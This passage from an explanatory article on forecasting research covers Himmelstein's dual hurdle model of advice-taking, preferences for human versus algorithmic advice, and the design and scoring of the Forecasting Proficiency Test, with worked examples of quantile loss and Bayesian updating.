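Only group A fits the usual interpretation. In group C, the four people who compromise give the advice the same weight as their own opinion, and the average is low because half the group ignores the advice. Real data tend to look more like group C, with one cluster of responses at 0, another at 1 and a third in between.

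Himmelstein's dual hurdle model, published in 2022, describes the response in two stages. The judge first declines the advice, adopts it or decides to compromise. Only a judge who compromises goes on to choose a weight between 0 and 1. The model estimates the probability of each first-stage choice and, separately, the average weight among those who compromise. Together these give the overall average:

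average weight = P(adopt) + P(compromise) × average weight among compromisers

For group C this is 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.3. Each part of the model can depend on conditions such as the adviser's competence or the distance between the advice and the judge's first estimate. A researcher can therefore see whether changing them makes more people consider the advice or makes those who compromise give it more weight.

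### What the model found in older experiments

Himmelstein and Budescu applied the model to data from three earlier studies. In one, people estimated the distances between European capitals, and they gave little weight to advice that was very close to their own estimate or very far from it. In the model, the low weight on close advice came from the first stage, where people mostly left their estimate alone, perhaps because a small correction hardly seemed worth making. The general tendency to favour one's own opinion came from the second stage, in the weights chosen by people who compromised.

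In another of the studies, *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people relied more on advice when it came from an algorithm. The effect weakened among people with forecasting expertise, and experienced professionals lost accuracy by relying less on algorithmic advice than lay people did. In the reanalysis, the preference for algorithms appeared in the first stage and not in the weights. Both lay people and experts were more likely to adopt advice outright when it came from an algorithm.

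*When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, a larger analysis by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues including Himmelstein, applied the model to more than 100,000 responses from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but the frequencies varied a great deal between studies and individuals. In some studies, people declined advice more often than they compromised.

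### Human and algorithmic advice

In *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, Himmelstein and Budescu (2023) tested whether people make more use of advice from a source they like, as organisers who combine human and machine forecasts, such as the SAGE team, might expect. In two studies of geopolitical forecasting, participants made forecasts, received advice from different sources and could then revise their forecasts. They also stated which sources they preferred.

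Participants preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics. In the second study, which also offered a hybrid of the two, they preferred the hybrid on both subjects. These preferences did not affect how persuasive the advice was. Its persuasiveness depended mainly on how far it was from the person's own forecast and how confident the adviser was compared with that person.

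In a third study, participants could choose whether to see advice, and in some cases seeing it reduced the bonus they could earn for accuracy. Himmelstein (2022) reports in *Effects of Hybridization on Trust in Forecasting Advice* that they still chose hybrid advice more often than purely human or purely algorithmic advice. Across the three studies, people revised their forecasts only about half the time, although the advice came from combined crowd judgments and would have improved accuracy on average. Himmelstein registered a further study to test whether people would revise more often if hybrid advice was available.

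The source of the advice may still matter in some conditions. When Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed their data with the dual hurdle model, they found a first-stage preference for algorithmic advice about events far in the future, which their original analysis had missed. Because this result came from a reanalysis, it needs to be confirmed in a new experiment.

The gap between what people say they prefer and what they use could help explain conflicting results in other research. Harvey and De Baets (2025), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, note that telling people how earlier forecasts turned out had opposite effects in studies of two kinds of forecasting task. One possible reason is that studies of one task asked people which forecasts they preferred, while studies of the other measured how far people followed advice.

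### Measuring persuasion without a first answer

In all these experiments, participants state an opinion before they receive advice, because the weight of advice can't be calculated without a first estimate. Stating it may change the result. Someone who has just written down 150 may stick to it to be consistent, or may think harder about the question than they otherwise would. Outside the laboratory, people often get advice before they have put a number on their own opinion. On his Georgia Tech profile, Himmelstein writes that belief revision depends on the format in which people report their beliefs as well as on the subject.

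His prize-winning dissertation research addresses this problem with planned missing data designs, in which researchers deliberately leave out some questions for randomly chosen participants and estimate the missing answers from the other data. The Psychometric Society describes his use of these designs as a way to support counterfactual inference, which means estimating what would have happened under different conditions. Here, the missing answer is what a person would have said without the advice.

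In a simplified example, researchers ask 300 people how likely a bill is to pass, and each person gives only one forecast. Half of them, chosen at random, forecast without advice, and their average is 40%. The other half first see advice of 80%, and their average is 52%. Because of the random assignment, the groups differ only by chance, so 40% is a fair estimate of what the second group would have said without advice. The advice moved their average by 12 of a possible 40 points, a weight of 0.3.

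To study individuals, researchers can predict each person's missing forecast from answers that both groups gave, such as forecasts on related questions. They can fill in several plausible values for each missing forecast, so that the final result reflects the uncertainty of the prediction. This method can't show whether a particular person declined advice, because declining means keeping exactly the same estimate and the predicted first estimate is too imprecise to compare that closely.

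## The Forecasting Proficiency Test

An organisation assessing a single job applicant or recruiting its first panel usually has no crowd to score people against. Himmelstein led the development of the Forecasting Proficiency Test (FPT) with Sophie Ma Zhu, Nikolay Petrov, Karger, Tetlock and four other co-authors. The test takes about an hour.

The test combines cognitive tasks, which researchers can score immediately, with forecasting questions about real events, which take weeks to resolve. An early version explained more than 60% of the variance in people's forecasting accuracy. In the 2025 versions of the preprint *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, the figure is 75%.

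### The cognitive tasks

The researchers tried 13 cognitive tests, which gave 20 scores. Some, such as the number series and the Cognitive Reflection Test, had also been in the HFC's intake tests. Others involved skills closer to forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *fpt-battery*, a public software package, runs most of the tests.

Denominator neglect is the tendency to judge a proportion by its top number and ignore the bottom one. *Denominator Neglect* (Helmer, 2026) describes a task in which people choose between two lotteries of gold and silver coins and try to collect as much gold as possible. In the software's standard version, one lottery has 10 coins, the other has 400, and people have five seconds to choose. If 2 of the 10 coins and 60 of the 400 are gold, the small lottery is better (20% against 15%), although the large one has 30 times as many gold coins. The large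 lottery is better in half of the 48 rounds, so someone who only counts gold coins gets half the rounds right. The skill of avoiding denominator neglect is close to sensitivity to base rates, which are how often things happen among all the cases where they could.

Bayesian updating means revising a probability by the right amount when new evidence arrives. In this task, the software draws balls from one of two urns and puts each ball back. Suppose one urn has 70 blue balls and 30 red, the other has 30 blue and 70 red, and each is equally likely at the start. After one blue ball, the chance that it came from the mostly blue urn is 70%. After two, it is

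0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 84%

A red ball would then bring the chance back to 70%. Participants estimate the chance that the urn is mostly blue in the easy version of the task, and the chance that the next ball is blue in the hard version. After two blue balls, the chance that the next ball is blue is 0.84 × 0.7 + 0.16 × 0.3, or about 64%.

In the number series task, people work out the rule behind a sequence. For example, the next number after 2, 5, 11, 23 is 47, because each number is one more than twice the previous number.

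The coherence task uses the questionnaire by Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein, in which people give probabilities for groups of related statements. For instance, the chance that gold closes above $3,000 can't be higher than the chance that it closes above $2,500. Researchers can check whether answers follow such rules without waiting for the outcome. Coherent answers can still be badly wrong, as when someone gives these two events chances of 80% and 90% and gold closes at $2,000.

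According to the preprint, base rate sensitivity and Bayesian reasoning predict accuracy even after controlling for traditional measures of general intelligence. *Bayesian Update* (Helmer, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.44 between the easy updating task and forecasting scores. The correlation was 0.29 after removing the part of those scores that a few of the best coin questions could predict. The updating task and the coin questions therefore overlap, but each adds some information.

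### Quantile forecasts and the S-score

In the test's forecasting questions, people predict quantities, such as the value of the US dollar in Russian rubles on a given date. They give five quantile forecasts, which are numbers they believe the outcome has a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of falling at or below. A wider gap between the first and last numbers expresses more uncertainty.

The researchers grade the answers with the S-score. Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, describe it as a proper scoring rule based on the distance between each quantile and the outcome. In the basic form of such a rule, if a forecaster gives the value q for probability p and the outcome is y, then

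loss = p × (y − q) if the outcome is above q

loss = (1 − p) × (q − y) if the outcome is below q

The table applies this to three invented forecasts, using only three quantiles to keep the arithmetic short. The outcome is 96, and lower losses are better.

| Values given for 5%, 50% and 95% | Loss at 5% | Loss at 50% | Loss at 95% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 90, 100 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 4.0 |
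| 88, 90, 92 (overconfident) | 0.4 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 7.2 |
| 50, 90, 130 (too cautious) | 2.3 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 7.0 |

All three forecasters have the same middle value, but the first scores best because their range is narrow and still contains the outcome.

The unequal penalties encourage people to report what they believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 95% chance that the outcome will be 100 or less, but considers answering 101 instead of 100. If the outcome is below 100, the change increases the penalty by 0.05 points. If it is above 101, the change reduces the penalty by 0.95. The expected increase is about 0.95 × 0.05 and the expected reduction about 0.05 × 0.95, so they cancel out. Moving further from 100 in either direction makes the expected score worse.

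A loss in rubles can't be averaged with a loss in dollars per gallon. In *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues put answers on a common scale by dividing each error by the standard deviation of the quantity's past values, which measures how widely those values spread around their average. If the standard deviation is 8 in the example above, the first forecaster's loss of 4 becomes 0.5, as does a loss of $0.20 on a fuel price with a standard deviation of $0.40.

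This adjustment helps researchers compare people who answered different questions, but it doesn't make the questions equally hard. A price that has risen steadily for years has a large standard deviation, yet its value next month may be easy to predict.

All the forecasting questions in Merkle and colleagues' studies were about quantities with a published history. Researchers can therefore reuse them with new dates, which suits a standard test. But the results are weaker evidence of how well people forecast one-off events, such as whether two countries will sign a treaty.

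### Quantiles compared with probabilities

Tournaments usually divide the possible values of a quantity into ranges and ask for the probability of each. For the ruble question, the ranges ran from "less than 80" to "greater than or equal to 95". In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) compared this format with quantile forecasts among 1,147 people recruited online.

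Participants made forecasts in five surveys. In the first and last surveys, they answered the same two sets of six questions with the formats swapped, so each person's two quantile scores came from different questions. The researchers also checked how well accuracy in the middle three surveys predicted accuracy in the first and last.

| Measure | Quantile format | Probability format |
|---|---|---|
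| Correlation between accuracy in the first and last surveys | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Consistency within a set of six questions (Cronbach's alpha) | 0.54 to 0.76 | 0.06 to 0.56 |
| Variance in first and last surveys explained by the other three | 66% | 17% |

Questions that asked for quantiles were clearly better at identifying consistently accurate forecasters than questions that asked for probabilities. Scores on some sets of six probability questions reflected almost no stable differences between people.

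Simulations by the same researchers suggest that quantile scores preserve more of the difference between forecasters than probability scores do, because quantile scores depend on the size of each miss. When the outcome is close to what people expected, probability forecasts all score within a narrow range, so good forecasters are hard to tell from average ones. When the outcome is a surprise, only a poor forecaster who put extreme confidence in an unlikely range can get a perfect probability score.

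*The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* also reports more errors and signs of confusion in the quantile format. The five numbers should rise from first to last, but some people gave them in reverse order, and others gave numbers that rose and then fell.

This confusion could account for some of the format's apparent advantage. Someone who misreads the instructions in one survey may misread them in the next, and so score badly both times for a reason unrelated to forecasting skill. Zhu and colleagues recommend the format for finding talented forecasters, but also call for clearer instructions and a better interface.

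### Choosing the cognitive tests

Giving everyone all the cognitive tests would take well over an hour, so Merkle and colleagues, including Himmelstein, looked for the most useful ones. They used IRT, in which the information a right-or-wrong question gives about a person's ability is

information = a² × P × (1 − P)

where a is the question's discrimination and P is the person's chance of answering correctly. With a = 2, the information is 1 when P is 50%, but only about 0.08 when P is 98%, as it might be for a strong candidate on an easy question. Merkle and colleagues treated each whole test as if it were one question and adapted the model to scores that can fall anywhere between a minimum and a maximum.

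Their first study had 170 participants, recruited on Facebook, who took the tests and forecast 15 quantities. The model's estimate of cognitive ability correlated at −0.71 with S-scores, for which lower is better. A plain average of the test results did almost as well, at −0.70, so the model was mainly useful for deciding which tests to keep.

The researchers then selected tests that gave the most information per minute. The short set included the Cognitive Reflection Test, both versions of the coin task, the number series, a vocabulary test and a short numeracy test. The longer set added two abstract reasoning tests.

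| Tests used | Typical time | Correlation with S-scores | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 103 minutes | −0.70 | 49% |
| Longer selection | 38 minutes | −0.67 | 45% |
| Short selection | 17 minutes | −0.61 | 37% |

The short set kept about three-quarters of the explained variance in one-sixth of the time. Merkle and colleagues chose its tests by how well each measured general performance on the cognitive tests, without using correlations with forecasting, so the chosen tests are less likely to suit only these 170 people.

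The second study, with 1,194 people and 36 forecasting questions, provides stronger evidence. The correlation was about −0.67 (explaining 45% of the variance), even when the researchers scored people with a model built on the first study. An organiser could therefore score a new person immediately, without fitting a new model.

The intake measures in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition (HFC) had explained only 11% to 14% of the variance. The new studies may have improved on this partly because they used more tests, asked for quantiles and gave participants similar sets of questions on a common schedule, while HFC forecasters chose many of their own questions and forecast at different times. Some of the correlation may also come from the answer format, since people who struggle with numerical tests are probably more likely to misunderstand quantiles.

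Merkle and colleagues also designed an adaptive test, which chooses each person's next task based on their results so far. They tried it by replaying the answers of 146 people from the first study, so nobody took the test in its adaptive form. The coin task came first and already had a correlation above 0.5 in absolute value. After about an hour, further tests added little.

However, the adaptive procedure put the tests in nearly the same order for everyone, so most of the time saved came from dropping slow or uninformative tests rather than from tailoring the order to each person. The researchers suggest that a fixed order, or separate orders for weak, average and strong candidates, might work instead.

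### How much of forecasting skill the test captures

The full test's 75% is higher than the 45% for cognitive tests alone and the 66% that Zhu and colleagues found for earlier quantile forecasts alone. These shares can't be added together because people who do well on the cognitive tests also tend to forecast well, so the cognitive tests can add only information that the forecasts don't already provide.

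A 75% share of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.87, which is very high for a psychological test. The figure could refer to people's raw accuracy scores, which would then need a reliability of at least 0.75, or to an estimate of stable skill with the luck removed, in which case the share for raw scores would be lower. The distinction matters to an employer because the HFC models explained estimated skill much better than they predicted accuracy on new questions.

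### A model of ability for quantile forecasts

Setti and colleagues, including Himmelstein, built an IRT model for the test's forecasting questions. It starts from each quantile's error, which is the forecast minus the outcome, divided by the standard deviation of the quantity's past values. For each question, the model estimates an expected error at each quantile and how widely people's errors spread around it. The spread depends on the person's ability, θ:

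spread = σ / e^(aθ)

Here σ is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination. If σ is 0.6 and a is 0.5, the spread is 0.6 for someone of average ability (θ = 0), about 0.22 at θ = 2 and about 1.63 at θ = −2. Better forecasters therefore stay closer to the expected answer.

The model estimates that expected answer mostly from the participants' own forecasts. If a price ends 10 rubles higher than it otherwise would have, everyone's error shifts by the same amount. The model attributes this shift to the question and leaves the ability estimates almost unchanged. People therefore don't lose points for a shock that everyone missed, but someone who foresaw it gets little credit. Crowd-based scores likewise give little credit to people who disagree with the crowd and turn out to be right.

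Setti and colleagues report that the ability estimates predicted accuracy on other questions well and were less uncertain than S-scores. They compare ability to skill at chess, where even the best player in the world sometimes loses. The questions' properties also stayed fairly stable over a month, which matters for reusing them in a test.

### Finding elite forecasters

In the preprint, two-thirds of superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile on the test. Suppose an organiser tests 1,000 people, 20 of whom are superforecasters, and keeps the top quarter. Those 250 people would include about 13 superforecasters, compared with about five in a random selection of 250. Superforecasters would still make up only about 5% of the group, and the organiser would have rejected about seven of them.

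The preprint also reports that the top 20% of test-takers forecast about as accurately as superforecasters. This is more encouraging, since most organisers want accurate forecasts and don't need forecasters with a particular title. Superforecasters earned theirs in a long tournament, where luck played some part and people could research questions and revise their forecasts for months. Someone can do well on a one-hour test without the patience for that work, or have the patience and do poorly on the test.

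The comparison is most convincing if it uses forecasts that didn't count towards the test score. Otherwise, the top 20% would include people who were lucky on those questions. The group's average also can't show whether its best members match the best superforecasters.

The cognitive tests are better at separating weak forecasters from average ones than at separating good ones from the best. In both of Merkle and colleagues' studies, most of the tests gave more information about people of below-average ability. Setti and colleagues found that harder forecasting questions measure skilled forecasters better, so a version of the test for strong candidates could include more of them.

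Researchers using a very different method also identified likely poor forecasters more reliably than the very best. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, used a language model to look for 60 patterns of reasoning in people's written explanations of their forecasts in the Good Judgment Project. The resulting scores correlated at 0.51 with forecasters' accuracy and at 0.46 in an independent dataset. The method needs only a written explanation, so it could supplement the FPT while an organiser waits for outcomes.

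The FPT takes an hour to complete, but its forecasting questions resolve weeks later, which remains a limitation. An organiser in a hurry could use the cognitive tasks to screen out weak candidates on the first day, then choose among the rest once the outcomes are known. This approach is much faster than a nine-month tournament, but it only partly solves the cold start problem.

### The forecaster training study

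The test's results are correlations, so they can't show whether teaching people to update probabilities or use base rates would make them better forecasters. An experiment that gives training to randomly chosen people could test this.

Himmelstein has joined Jessie Barker, Karger, Atanasov, Budescu and two others in a study of forecaster training. In *Forecasting Training Survey*, Barker, Karger and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict how much different training modules would improve accuracy, with a chance of payment for good predictions. The survey was due to close at the end of 2025. Researchers can compare such predictions with a study's results, which makes it harder to claim afterward that the results were obvious.
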